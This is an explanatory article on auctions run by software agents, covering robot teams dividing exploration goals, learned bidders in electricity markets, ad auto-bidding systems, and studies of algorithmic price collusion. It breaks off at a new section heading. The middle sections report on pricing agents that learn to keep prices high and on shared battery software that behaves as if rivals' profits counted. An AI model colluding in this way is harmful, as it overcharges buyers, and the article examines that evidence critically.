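Zlot, Stentz and colleagues (2002), in *Multi-Robot Exploration Controlled by a Market Economy*, describe a system from Carnegie Mellon University that uses imaginary money. A program acting for the human operator pays robots for new information, and driving costs them money. Each robot repeats this cycle:

1. It picks goal points in unmapped areas and inserts each into its planned tour where it adds the least distance.
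2. It values each goal at w × (unknown cells near the goal) − (added distance). The weight w says how many metres of driving a new cell is worth.
3. It offers its goals one by one to the robots in radio contact. The minimum price P is its own valuation plus a fixed mark-up.
4. Every other robot calculates its own valuation v. If v is above P, it bids P + 0.9(v − P).
5. The highest bidder takes over the goal and pays its bid. If nobody bids, the seller keeps the goal.
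6. The robot drives to its first goal, picks new ones when it arrives, and offers all its remaining goals again.

Suppose a goal has 60 unknown cells around it and each cell is worth w = 0.5 m of driving, so visiting the goal earns 30. The seller would have to drive an extra 20 m to reach it, leaving a profit of 10. With a 10% mark-up, the minimum price is 11. Robot B would drive an extra 9 m, so it values the goal at 21 and bids 20. Robot C would drive an extra 17 m, so it values the goal at 13 and bids 12.8. Robot D would drive an extra 22 m and doesn't bid. The goal goes to B, which has the shortest extra drive.

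With a factor of 0.9, the formula from Zlot and colleagues lets B keep only 1 of the 10 by which its valuation exceeds the minimum price, although they write that the buyer keeps the larger share of the gain. This doesn't affect who wins, because every robot uses the same factor and the one with the highest valuation always bids most.

Robots can correct mistakes by reselling goals. For example, a robot that wins two goals in opposite directions at the same moment can sell one of them when it reaches its next stop. If a robot breaks down, no robot visits its goals at first, but the others later pick new goals in the same area because mapping the unknown cells there still earns money. If a seller offers a goal in an area that another robot has already mapped, that robot tells the seller, which cancels the sale.

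The researchers tested the system on four robots with wheels and ultrasonic sensors in a cluttered hall of about 45 × 30 m. They divided the area mapped by the total distance the robots travelled.

| How robots picked goals | Communication | Area mapped, m² per metre |
|---|---|---|
| At random | yes | 1.4 |
| By dividing unknown space into ever smaller squares | yes | 1.4 |
| Nearest unexplored area | yes | 0.85 |
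| At random | none | 0.41 |

Each figure is an average of ten runs, excluding the best and the worst. To map 500 m², the team would drive about 360 m in total with communication and 1,220 m without it.

Zlot and colleagues credit negotiation with this 3.4-fold improvement, but the silent robots also could not share maps or warn each other about areas already covered. That information may have mattered a lot. In the third row, robots that picked the nearest area traded very few goals, because the robot that found a goal was usually the closest to it, yet they still mapped twice as much per metre as the silent team. Robots that shared maps without trading would have made a better comparison. The tests also covered only a working radio and no radio, not an intermittent link like the one Matignon's robots had.

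### An auction on a line

In *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination*, Koenig, Tovey and colleagues (2006) analyse a simpler auction for robots that know where the targets are. Each robot bids the distance that a target would add to its shortest route. The robot with the lowest bid wins that target, and the team then bids again for the remaining ones.

Put robot A at 0 and robot B at 10 on a line, with targets at 2, 6 and 9.

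| Round | A's bids for 2, 6 and 9 | B's bids for 2, 6 and 9 | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 6, 9 | 8, 4, 1 | 9 to B, for 1 |
| 2 | 2, 6, sold | 7, 3, sold | 2 to A, for 2 |
| 3 | sold, 4, sold | sold, 3, sold | 6 to B, for 3 |

A drives 2 and B drives 4, a total of 6, and no other division is shorter. If the robots lose contact before the auction and each serves every target, A drives 9 and B drives 8, a total of 17. That is 11 more units of travel, but at equal speeds all three targets are visited just as soon, by the time each robot has driven 4 units. Both robots keep driving after that because neither knows which targets the other has visited.

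Auctioning targets one at a time can shorten the team's total travel when the targets lie close together. Suppose five robots each stand 100 m from a target of their own, and the five targets are 1 m apart in a row. If the robots bid for all the targets at once, each wins its own and they drive 500 m in total. If the targets are auctioned one at a time, a robot that has won the first target in the row can bid 1 m for the next, and so on down the row. That robot visits all five targets and drives 104 m.

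Letting robots bid on every possible bundle of targets would give the best allocation, but 20 targets make more than a million bundles. Koenig and colleagues proved that the one-at-a-time auction never produces more than twice the shortest possible total travel on known ground, even if robots estimate their routes with a quick approximation. It can produce one and a half times as much. For example, with robots at 0 and 2 on a line and targets at 1 and 3, both robots bid 1 for the target at 1. If the tie goes to the robot at 2, it also wins the other target and drives a total of 3, while splitting the targets between the robots would have taken 2. The guarantee covers only total travel, so one robot may do most of the work while its teammates stand idle.

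### When bids and awards go missing

An auction depends on several messages, and the effect of losing one depends on which it is. *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments* (Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge, 2020) studies auctions in which a winner has to acknowledge its award, and the auctioneer visits the target itself if it hears nothing. If each message has a 20% chance of getting lost, the award fails to arrive 20% of the time, and the auctioneer goes in place of the better-placed winner. In another 16% of cases the award arrives but the acknowledgement doesn't, so both robots go. In the remaining 64%, only the winner goes. The rule wastes some trips, but a robot goes to every target. An auctioneer that assumed its awards had arrived would leave a fifth of the targets unvisited.

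Otte and colleagues compared six auctions in simulation, with communication ranging from perfect to none, and also ran experiments with real quadrotors. Many of the auctions performed about equally well when communication was perfect, but they deteriorated in different ways as it got worse, so the best choice depended on the quality of the link. Auctions with several rounds were easy to improve by repeating the list of earlier winners in later rounds.

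Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, compared auctions with other methods in simulation, using four robots and ten known targets. In one test, the robots had to agree on a complete plan before moving, while half of all messages were lost. An allocation counted as viable if every target appeared on exactly one robot's route, and as stable if it then stayed the same for a set number of rounds. In a separate test, the robots carried out whole missions, revising their plans as they went. The last column gives the longest distance any robot drove, averaged over 24 kinds and degrees of bad communication.

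| Method | How robots decide | Viable plans, of 100 | Stable plans, of 100 | Longest route in missions, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACBBA | auction of bundles of targets | 35 | 9 | 26.9 |
| PI | robots claim targets that add little to their routes | 18 | 3 | 29.1 |
| DGA | robots evolve plans for the whole team and exchange them | 5 | 4 | 24.5 |
| HIPC | each robot predicts its teammates' choices, then compares claims | 100 | 100 | 25.1 |
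| DMCHBA | each robot calculates the whole team's assignment | 100 | 100 | 24.8 |

The auction did badly when robots had to agree on a plan before moving, but in missions its longest route was only about 10% longer than the best. DGA almost never produced a viable plan at 50% message loss, probably because it accepts a teammate's plan only when every piece has arrived. It still had the shortest routes in missions, where a moving robot can act on an imperfect plan and repair it later. The auction did worse on total travel, at 95.7 steps against 67.0 for HIPC. Robots that missed the news of a completed visit went to the same target again, and even the best method averaged more than one repeat visit per mission.

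In the planning test, the robots stood still and all knew each other's positions and every target from the start, so they could make the same calculation without sending messages. This makes DMCHBA's perfect record in that test less impressive.

The same method works for an auction. In *Communication-Free Distributed Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Partial Observations Using Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2026), each robot estimates its teammates' positions from what it senses and runs the whole auction by itself, using the same fixed rule as the others. On the line, A and B could reach the total of 6 without messages if each knew where the other stood. Wrong estimates can make a robot take on too many targets or too few. If A placed B at 20, A would serve all three targets and the total would be 13. If A placed B at 3, A would leave all the targets to B, and nobody would visit the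 target at 2.

### An auction inside a current exploration system

MACE, the 2026 planner from Rossano and colleagues that lets robots skip meetings, also uses an auction. When robots are in contact, they choose one among them to run it. A robot bids more for an unexplored region when the region is closer, when the robot expects to see more area there, and when the region is farther from those teammates have claimed. The highest bidder wins the region and drops out, and the rest bid again, with lower bids for regions close to the one just claimed. A robot on its own picks a region with the same formula, based on the last claims it heard about.

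This is much like Burgard's assignment of frontiers, which also lowers the value of places near a chosen target. One robot does the calculation and sends out the results, so "auction" here is mostly a name for dividing up regions one by one. MACE explored faster in simulation than the strategies it was compared with, but they used the same auction, so the comparison doesn't show how well the auction works.

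### Teammates and rivals

Bidders in a commercial auction want different outcomes. Each knows its own costs and may gain by misstating them, as the electricity generators in the next section do. Koenig and colleagues explain that strategic behaviour does not arise in a robot team because one designer controls both the auction and the robots' objectives. Zlot's robots bid slightly less than their valuation of a goal, but they use a fixed formula, so anyone who knows the minimum price can work out the valuation from the bid.

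As in a market, information is hidden and communication is limited. Only B knows its tour and what it has mapped, and the radio may fail before A finds out. But the robots have no conflict of interest, and the auction is simply an efficient way to divide a calculation among them. Engineers wrote the bidding rules by hand, so none of these systems uses anything learned from a game.

The survey *Multi-Robot System for Cooperative Exploration in Unknown Environments* (2025) warns that robots in such markets might behave strategically and make the team less efficient. Robots with fixed bidding rules can't do this, but robots that learn their own rules might if each is rewarded with its own profit, because they could find that honest bids earn them less. Zlot and colleagues suggested adding simple learning to the negotiation. A designer who did so would have to reward the robots for the whole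 team's result to avoid this problem.

If A and B belonged to rival companies and a customer paid each company whatever it bid, honest bids would earn no profit. A can reach the target at 2 for a cost of 2, while B, which is already serving 9 and 6, would need another 4. A could ask for 3.9 and still win, but it doesn't know B's costs. If it asks for 4.5, the target goes to B and total travel rises from 6 to 8. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) explains more generally that a rational bidder overstates its costs when it receives its own bid as payment.

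The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism removes this temptation by paying each company what its participation saves the others. B would drive 8 to serve all three targets alone but drives 4 when A takes part, so A receives 4. A would drive 9 alone but drives 2 when B takes part, so B receives 7. If A claimed a cost of 3, it would still receive 4, but if it claimed 5, the customer would give all the targets to B and A would lose its profit of 2. Researchers have proposed similar payments for separately owned robots that share space. *Paying for Space* (2026) charges agents for the costs they impose on others when they avoid collisions, and *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (2026) describes payments that give agents no incentive to misreport what each step costs them.

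However, the customer has to pay 11 for 6 units of driving to get honest bids. If A and B secretly agree to double all their stated costs, the work is divided as before but the customer pays 22. The guarantee of truthfulness also assumes that the customer finds the cheapest allocation, which is impractical for large routing problems, so it may not hold for the quick one-at-a-time auction.

Rivalry would also disrupt the free exchange of information that helped Zlot's robots. A rival that has already mapped an area has no reason to warn a seller, and it might keep its map to itself or charge for it. A bad radio link would make cheating harder to detect, because a robot that says it never received an award could be telling the truth.

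## Generators that learn to bid in an electricity market

Companies that own power stations also sell electricity through auctions, but unlike robots on one team, each company keeps its own profit. *A Reinforcement Learning Model to Assess Market Power Under Auction-Based Energy Pricing* (Nanduri and Das, 2007), the auction paper that Meisheri and colleagues cited, is about this kind of market.

In a day-ahead electricity market, generators state how much power they offer to supply the next day and at what price. A system operator accepts the cheapest offers until they cover the expected demand, subject to the limits of the power lines.

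### Three pricing rules

The operator then needs a rule for paying the generators it has accepted:

- Under uniform pricing, all of them receive the price of the most expensive accepted offer.
- Under pay-as-bid pricing, each receives the price it asked for.
- Under second-price uniform pricing, all of them receive one price, but it comes from the next offer in the ranking, so the most expensive generator does not set it. Depending on the design, this is the accepted offer just below or the cheapest rejected one.

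Market power is a seller's ability to keep prices above the competitive level. Suppose buyers need 150 MW for one hour, whatever the price, and generators A and B can each supply 100 MW. A's power costs $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to produce and B's costs $30. If both offer at cost, A sells 100 MW, B sells the remaining 50 MW, and both are paid the uniform price of $30 per MWh.

But buyers need B's 50 MW. If B asks for the highest price the market allows, say $1,000, everyone pays $1,000. B earns a profit of $48,500 instead of nothing, and A earns $98,000 without changing its offer. The table shows what buyers pay in total under each rule. For the second-price rule, it uses the second-highest accepted offer, because both generators' offers are accepted and there is no rejected offer to use.

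| Pricing rule | Both offer at cost | A offers $20, B offers $1,000 | A offers $999, B offers $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $4,500 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Pay-as-bid | $3,500 | $52,000 | $149,900 |
| Second-price uniform | $3,000 | $3,000 | $149,850 |

Pay-as-bid looks much cheaper in the middle column, but A would soon learn that it could ask for almost as much as B. Under the second-price rule, A's offer sets the price for both generators. B cannot push the price up, and at $20 it would lose money and might refuse to sell. A gains by raising its offer to just below B's. No pricing rule removes market power when buyers need both generators. If demand were only 90 MW, either could supply it alone and would undercut a rival that asked for $1,000.

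### What the simulated generators learned

Nanduri and Das studied how much market power each rule allows when generators bid as cleverly as they can. They simulated eight generators on a network of 12 buses, the points where power stations, customers and lines connect. Each generator learned from its profits which offers to make, given the previous day's loads (the demand at each point) and prices.

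The learning method keeps a table with a value for every combination of situation s and offer a. It aims for the highest average profit per day, so it does not discount future profits. In its usual form, the method updates the table after each day by

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r − ρ + max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Here r is the day's profit, ρ is the average daily profit so far, s′ is the next day's situation, b ranges over the offers available then, and α sets how fast the table changes. Suppose a generator has averaged $10,000 a day and a new offer earns $14,000. If the offer's old value and the best value for the next day are both zero and α is 0.1, the offer's value rises to 400. If the offer had earned $8,000 instead, its value would fall to −200.

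The offers settled after about 250 simulated days. Markups, the amounts by which prices exceeded costs, were 50 to 60% lower under the second-price rule. The type of auction and the level of demand affected market power, but congestion did not. Congestion occurs when a full power line forces the operator to use a more expensive generator on the other side.

These results would help someone who designs a market. They give little evidence of how well a learned bidder would do in a real one, because the bids were used to test the rules.

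In principle, the market has most of the features that Meisheri and colleagues were looking for. Yesterday's loads and prices are public, but rivals' offers are hidden, and a generator's best offer depends on whether another would undercut it. Each generator chooses its own offer, although a central operator then decides who sells. The law also restricts communication by forbidding generators to agree on prices.

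Pommerman's two teams gain nothing from each other's success. In the market, A and B compete to sell, but both gain from a high price. The buyers who pay it take no actions in the game.

"Game" here has its economic meaning, a model of decision-makers whose results depend on each other's choices, and nothing in the study came from a game that people play.

### Learners that mistake each other for the weather

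A learner's offers may settle without being good offers. In *Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation*, Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues (2024) separate the two by measuring two quantities:

- The prediction error is the difference between the profit a generator expects and the profit it receives.
- The optimality deficit is the extra profit it could earn by switching to its best offer while its rivals keep theirs.

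If every generator's deficit is zero, the market is at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing its own offer alone.

In a simulated day-ahead market, each generator chose one of 30 offers, which combined three possible quantities with ten possible prices. A single learning generator found the correct monopoly price. With three learners and no hidden costs, the generators' error in predicting their profits fell almost to zero, but their deficit did not, so they still earned less than they could have.

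The cause is non-stationarity. Each generator's table covered only its own offers, so the generator could not distinguish a change in a rival's bidding from a change in demand. An offer might look poor only because it did badly while rivals were still experimenting.

In the next experiment, two firms could choose any price, and the two algorithms compared differed only in the critic. DDPG gives each firm a critic that sees only that firm's own offer, while MADDPG uses a centralised critic that sees every firm's offers during training. MADDPG considerably reduced both the error and the deficit. When firms could also choose how much to sell, those trained with DDPG made more profit than those trained with MADDPG, which a market designer could mistake for a sign that the rules invite abuse.

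This is a reason to be cautious about any study that infers market power from learned bids, probably including the one from 2007. The remedy has less support than Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues suggest. They prove that a centralised value table will converge to the true profits if every combination of offers keeps occurring, and conclude that the firms will reach a Nash equilibrium. But firms with accurate profit estimates may still not reach one, since naive learners can cycle forever even in rock-paper-scissors. The experiments also used only three runs per setting.

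MADDPG is a partial example of transfer. It was introduced on the Multi-Particle Environments, the small game-like tasks in Tessera and colleagues' audit, and here it beat an alternative in a market, but only a simulated one. Real rivals would not give each other's critics access to their bids.

*Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (Kell, Forshaw and McGough, 2020) also draws policy advice from a simulation, this one of the British market in 2018 with 60 companies and 1,085 power plants. Prices rose by about 25% once a company or cooperating group that bid strategically controlled more than about 11% of capacity, and they climbed steeply above about 35%. A price cap of roughly twice the average price removed most of the effect. The group's cooperation was built into the model, so these results do not show whether companies would learn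 to cooperate.

### High prices without an agreement

Competition law generally forbids companies from agreeing on prices, but not from charging high prices independently. Algorithmic collusion could fall between the two, because pricing programs might learn to keep prices high together without being told to and without exchanging messages.

The best-known evidence comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Simulated sellers used Q-learning, which keeps a table of values much like the one above but discounts future profits. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable,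 which is how human cartels sustain high prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. Each seller chooses among 15 prices and remembers both sellers' last prices. The researchers measure the outcome with a collusion index:

CI = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

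The index averaged 0.668, which corresponds to an average price of about 1.775. This is above the competitive price of 1.473 and below the monopoly price of 1.925. When one seller was forced to cut its price, its rival's price also fell, and in 98% of pairs both sellers then returned to their old pattern.

The researchers then stopped the learning and tested whether the sellers really punish each other:

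- They forced one seller to raise its price, which helps its rival. In 960 pairs, the rival still cut its price as if it had been attacked.
- They started the sellers from every possible combination of prices. In 914 pairs, the sellers always ended up in the same pattern, so their return after a price cut does not show that the punishment is over.
- They calculated the best response to each seller. A single price cut did not pay in 92% of pairs, but the best plan for undercutting raised profits by 17.5% on average.

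A seller could therefore have made more money by undercutting, but had never learned how. The reaction to a price rise is the weakest of these objections, since a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the agreed price. The 17.5% figure is stronger evidence against the theory, because punishment should make undercutting unprofitable. However, a real rival would keep learning and might not remain exploitable for long.

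When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired sellers from different training runs, the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar drop when they re-paired sellers that kept learning. The extra profit fell from 85% of the possible gain to about 20%, then partly recovered as the new partners adapted to each other.

Separately trained partners failed in the same way in the corridor task and the Prediction Game. That was a defect because the designers wanted agents that could cooperate with anyone. In a market, the same failure protects buyers. Two agents that learn to coordinate without communicating have achieved the goal of a Dec-POMDP, but if they are competing sellers, their customers pay higher prices.

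Another objection is that learning is slow. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that Calvano's sellers needed about a million steps, which would take about 114 years at one price change an hour. In an electricity market that clears every five minutes, it would still take about nine and a half years, and conditions would change in the meantime. The same paper finds that more advanced algorithms learn collusive pricing much faster, though only in some runs.

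Companies could instead train their programs in a simulator, but the programs may stop colluding once they enter the market. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that collusion broke down when researchers moved policies from the training environment to the market. It also reports that sellers that experiment enough do not collude at all, and it finds little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices.

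*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler programs can also end up overcharging buyers. These programs estimate demand from past sales and then choose the best price, without threatening or punishing anyone. It matters to a court whether a high price comes from a cartel-like strategy or a poor model of demand, but buyers are overcharged in both cases.

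### Collusion or a full power line?

Sellers in an electricity market cannot see each other's offers, which makes coordination harder. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated four generators on a seven-bus network, trained with centralised critics. After each auction, a generator saw its own output and profit and the price at every bus. It then chose its next offer based on its own history, without communicating with the others.

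They trained the generators in 18 versions of the market, with and without limits on the power lines and with different levels of demand and cost. Markups were modest without line limits and much higher with them. Nanduri and Das, by contrast, had found that congestion did not matter. The two studies used different networks and learning methods, so congestion may matter more in some networks than in others.

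High prices alone do not show collusion, since B in the example could raise the price to the cap by itself. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore applied three tests to the three versions that looked most suspicious:

1. They forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit. In a collusive market, the others should lower their offers for a while to punish it, then raise them again.
2. They retrained the generators with almost no memory and little concern for future profits. Collusion should become harder, because it depends on remembering what rivals did and caring about the consequences.
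3. They let the generators take turns choosing the most profitable offer. In a collusive market, the first to change should gain at first and end up worse off.

In the two versions with low demand, the results were consistent with collusion. In the third, which had higher demand, the generators' high profits seemed to come from their positions on the network.

In the test with short memories, however, the punishments disappeared but the offers did not fall consistently. Much of the high price must therefore have come from the full power lines, and the study does not show how much collusion added. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's objection also applies to the punishment test, which did not check whether generators react the same way when a rival raises its price. The researchers also did not pair generators from different training runs.

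Real markets would also be harder to learn. Demand and costs stayed fixed throughout the 100,000 training auctions, which would take more than 11 years at one an hour. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Modeling, Simulating, and Optimizing Energy Markets* (Levy, Segev and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer simulator, which grew out of work with Israel's grid operator. Both the generators and the operator can learn in it, but these results are simulated too.

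### Rival batteries that use the same software

The evidence from a real power market is about batteries in Australia. They charge when power is cheap, usually around midday when solar output is high, and sell it in the evening. The market holds an auction every five minutes, so owners leave most of the bidding to software, as many advertisers do in online auctions.

In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) used public documents to identify the bidding software of 42 batteries and studied their offers between April 2025 and February 2026. Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic ran about two-thirds of the batteries' total capacity. Many of the batteries belonged to competing companies.

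Batteries with the same software tended to change their offers at the same times. The link grew stronger after July 2025, when the market operator began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region had stored. For batteries in the same region, the average correlation in timing rose from 0.22 to 0.35. But this does not prove coordination, because programs with the same forecasts will react the same way even if each serves only its own client.

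Eschenbaum therefore looked for batteries that gave up profit in a way that helped their rivals. He recalculated thousands of past auctions to see what would have happened if one battery had offered more power at a lower price. Suppose the change would have earned that battery an extra $100 but, by lowering the price, cost competitors' batteries with the same software $125. An owner interested only in its own profit would have made the change. If batteries regularly hold back in such cases, they behave as if their rivals' profits counted at least 100/125 = 0.8 times as much as their own.

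The estimated weight was close to 1 during the evening peak when one product controlled roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity offered at around the market price. Below 30% there was no sign of the effect, and above 70% there were too few competing owners to test for it. Eschenbaum estimates that the lost competition cost consumers about 5.5 million Australian dollars a year. That is small for a market that supplies most of the country's electricity, but the number of batteries is growing quickly.

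He also tested other explanations. Any extra supply lowers the price for everyone, so he formed 500 artificial groups of similar batteries with different software. None explained the behaviour as well as the real groups. The effect was strongest in offers changed within 15 minutes of an auction, when owners could predict the price well, so hindsight probably does not explain it.

Hidden costs, such as wear on the battery, are harder to rule out. Eschenbaum concludes that they would have to be implausibly large in every range where he found the effect. But for Fluence's batteries at a share of 30% to 40%, a hidden cost of $8 per MWh would be enough to explain the effect, and his estimates of the value of stored energy vary by up to $11. The evidence for a threshold at 30% is therefore weakest just above that share. The results for higher shares are more secure, particularly for Tesla's software.

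The study does not show that the software learned to collude. Public descriptions of the software mention forecasts, owners' settings and optimisation, but not whether any of it learned by trial and error. Eschenbaum infers the software's goal from its offers, so he cannot tell whether a programmer chose that goal or it arose by accident.

Shared software also weakens the comparison with partially observable games. If one company's program calculates offers for competing owners, they do not need to exchange messages, and the program may have information that no single owner has. Execution may then be partly centralised, even though each battery formally bids for itself. Shared software could also remove the protection that buyers get when separately trained sellers fail to coordinate, because the rivals' offers would come from the same program. Competition authorities that measure concentration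 by ownership would still count the owners as independent.

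## Bidding agents in online auctions

Advertisers, like the owners of the Australian batteries, leave most of their bidding to software. When someone opens a page with ad space, the platform auctions that space while the page loads. An advertiser gives the software a budget, an end date and a goal, such as maximizing sales, and the software sets the bid for each impression (one showing of an ad to one person). Zhou, Loh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest*, say that Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, sets such bids billions of times a day.

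A bidder does not know its rivals' budgets or bids, and often learns only whether it won and what it paid. If it loses with a bid of 5, it can conclude that somebody bid more, but not how much more. The auction platform often also supplies the bidding software for competing advertisers, so execution may be partly centralised, as with the batteries.

### How much to bid

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. An advertiser that bids exactly what an impression is worth to it gains nothing by winning, so it should bid less, a practice known as bid shading. How much less depends on the rivals:

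expected gain = (value − bid) × probability of winning

If an ad impression is worth 10 to a bidder and the only rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, a bid of b wins with probability b/10.

| Bid | Probability of winning | Gain from a win | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Consider an auction in which the winner pays its own bid. An item is worth 10 to a bidding agent, and its only rival is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 10. A bid of b then wins with probability b/10, and the bid that maximizes expected profit is 5. With two such rivals bidding independently, the probability of winning falls to (b/10)², and the best bid rises to about 6.67. An agent that doesn't know how many others are bidding therefore doesn't know how far below the item's value to bid.

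A limited budget lowers the best bid further. Over 1,000 auctions like the one in the table, a bidder that always bids 5 wins about 500 and spends 2,500. If it has only 900 to spend, it runs out after about 180 wins and gains 900. If it bids 3 instead, it wins about 300 auctions, spends the same 900 and gains 2,100. With the lower bid, its money lasts all day and it wins the impressions that rivals value least.

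In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest losing bid, so without a budget limit the best bid is the full value. With a budget, the best policy is to multiply every value by the same factor. For example, an advertiser with a budget of 8 might see three impressions in turn, worth 4, 10 and 6 and costing 3, 6 and 2. If it bids its full values, it buys the first, can't afford the second, and buys the third, for a total value of 10. If it bids 0.65 times its values, it loses the first and buys the other two, for a total of 16.

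The right factor depends on prices later in the day, which nobody knows yet. Much of the work on learned bidding is about adjusting this factor as the day goes on.

### One bidder against a random market

A Pommerman agent has two opponents and can often see what they are doing, while an advertiser may have thousands, none of which matters much individually. *DynamAuction* (Patard, Pla et al., 2026) describes it as standard to combine all the competition into a single, randomly varying price, which the advertiser must outbid to win. This turns a partially observable stochastic game into a single-agent problem, much as the dead teammate and scripted opponents did in the 2019 Pommerman study. Self-play, which the strongest learned game players depend on, has no role here because the model contains no opponent.

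The simplification works as long as rivals don't react. It is less reliable when only a few bidders want an impression, or when a platform gives thousands of advertisers the same new software. If those advertisers all save money for the evening, evening prices will rise above those in the training data.

In a paper on blockchain auctions, Seoev, Gremyachikh and colleagues (2025) describe a 2018 method for bidding on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The method grouped hundreds of thousands of merchants and consumers, then trained each merchant group as an agent. Training used a centralised critic, in the style of the MADDPG algorithm that Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues tried in an electricity market. The method beat a single-agent learner in experiments on millions of impressions. Total revenue was higher when the agents shared a reward than when each pursued its own. However, shared rewards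 among competing merchants raise the same concerns about market power as shared software among rival batteries.

Developers also rarely let an agent learn by trial and error in live auctions, because its mistakes would waste advertisers' money. Instead, they use offline reinforcement learning, which trains the agent on logs of past bidding. These logs contain results only for bids that somebody made. If every logged bid for some kind of impression was between 2 and 4, a value network will still produce an estimate for a bid of 9, and the log has no data to correct that estimate if it is far too high. An algorithm that picks the bid with the highest estimate tends to pick these overestimated bids. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the logged behaviour, which also limits how much it can improve.

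### A benchmark with 48 rivals

*AuctionNet* (Su, Huo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Alibaba and Peking University, models advertising auctions as a partially observable stochastic game between 48 bidding agents. Each agent knows its own budget and what each impression is worth to it, but not its rivals' budgets or strategies. A game has more than 500,000 impressions over 48 steps, and at each step an agent chooses the number it multiplies its values by to set its bids.

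A generative neural network trained on real platform data produces the impressions, so Alibaba does not have to publish its customers' records. The simulated customers resemble real ones overall but differ in some ways, such as the share of people at one loyalty level.

Su and colleagues compared seven types of agent in seven rounds, reassigning the advertisers each time so that no method always had the largest budgets. A linear programming method that learns no policy performed best, beating an offline reinforcement learning method and two methods that imitate logged bidding. At each step, the linear programming method treats the remaining impressions as items to pack into a limited budget and favours those with the most value for their cost. This is weak evidence against learning, because they used the learning algorithms in their original form, without adapting them to auctions.

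AuctionNet includes 500 million logged bidding records for training and became the basis of a 2024 NeurIPS competition that attracted more than 1,500 teams. An agent trained on these records learns without competing against other agents, even though the benchmark itself is a game.

### Live tests at Alibaba and Pinterest

Alibaba has published unusually detailed results from real auctions. Mou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*, tested a learned bidder on Taobao for 19 days with 6,000 advertisers. It has three parts:

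- A planner drafts how much of the budget to spend in each of the day's 96 quarter-hours.
- A controller works out the bidding factor that should produce this spending.
- An evaluator predicts how much value a plan will bring. It learned this from 200,000 logged bidding records of 10,000 advertisers.

The planner first learns to imitate logged plans, then changes them to raise the evaluator's score. Two constraints keep it from exploiting the evaluator's errors. Its plans must stay close to the logged ones, and a request for a slightly better result may change a plan only slightly. Without these constraints, the planner produced some plans that overspent and others in which cumulative spending fell, which is impossible. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, needed a similar constraint.

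The table shows how the new bidder did against four earlier ones, according to Alibaba's own figures. Sales value is the value of the goods sold through the ads.

| Earlier bidder | How it learned | Change in sales value | Change in advertising cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffBid | imitating logged bidding | +3.00% | +1.10% |
| Decision Transformer | imitating logged bidding | +3.30% | +0.66% |
| USCB | reinforcement learning in a hand-built simulator | +3.43% | −0.78% |
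| MOPO | offline reinforcement learning with a learned model of the market | +3.13% | −1.77% |

The gain was also about 3% for 4,000 advertisers whose records were not in the training data. Mou and colleagues say that a gain above 2% is worth millions of yuan in extra sales a day.

The four gains are consistent, but the researchers report no margins of error. All four earlier bidders were learned, so the test does not show whether the new one would beat a good linear program. Advertisers on one platform compete for the same impressions, and the test did not measure how much of the gain came at the expense of other advertisers.

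*Bid2X* (2025) describes another live test on Taobao. A large model trained to predict the effects of bids chose the bid whose predicted cost was closest to the remaining budget. It beat one of the platform's best reinforcement learning bidders on every business measure, including sales value, so accurate prediction may matter more in these auctions than learning from rewards.

Pinterest uses reinforcement learning more cautiously, to tune an ordinary feedback controller that sets the bids. The controller compares a campaign's results with a target, such as planned spending, and adjusts the bid to close the gap. Two settings determine how strongly it reacts to the current gap and to the gap accumulated over time. Once a day, the learned policy can raise or lower each setting by a fixed percentage or leave it alone, so it has only nine options. Zhou and colleagues explain that a network that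 bid directly could fail badly in ways that are hard to diagnose.

For each option, the network predicts the change in budget use and in cost per click compared with the normal settings. The policy picks the option with the highest

score = change in budget use − β × change in cost per click

where β falls as the campaign nears its end. If an option should raise budget use by 2% and cost per click by 1%, it scores −1 with β = 3 and loses to the normal settings, which score 0. With β = 0.5 it scores 1.5 and wins. Early in a campaign the policy therefore saves money, and near the end it spends what is left.

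In a live test, cost per click fell by 0.25% without a drop in revenue, and costs stayed lower in two months of measurements after launch. The policy considers only the current day's results, so Pinterest did not have to solve the problem of delayed reward.

### Sealed bids in a quarter of a second

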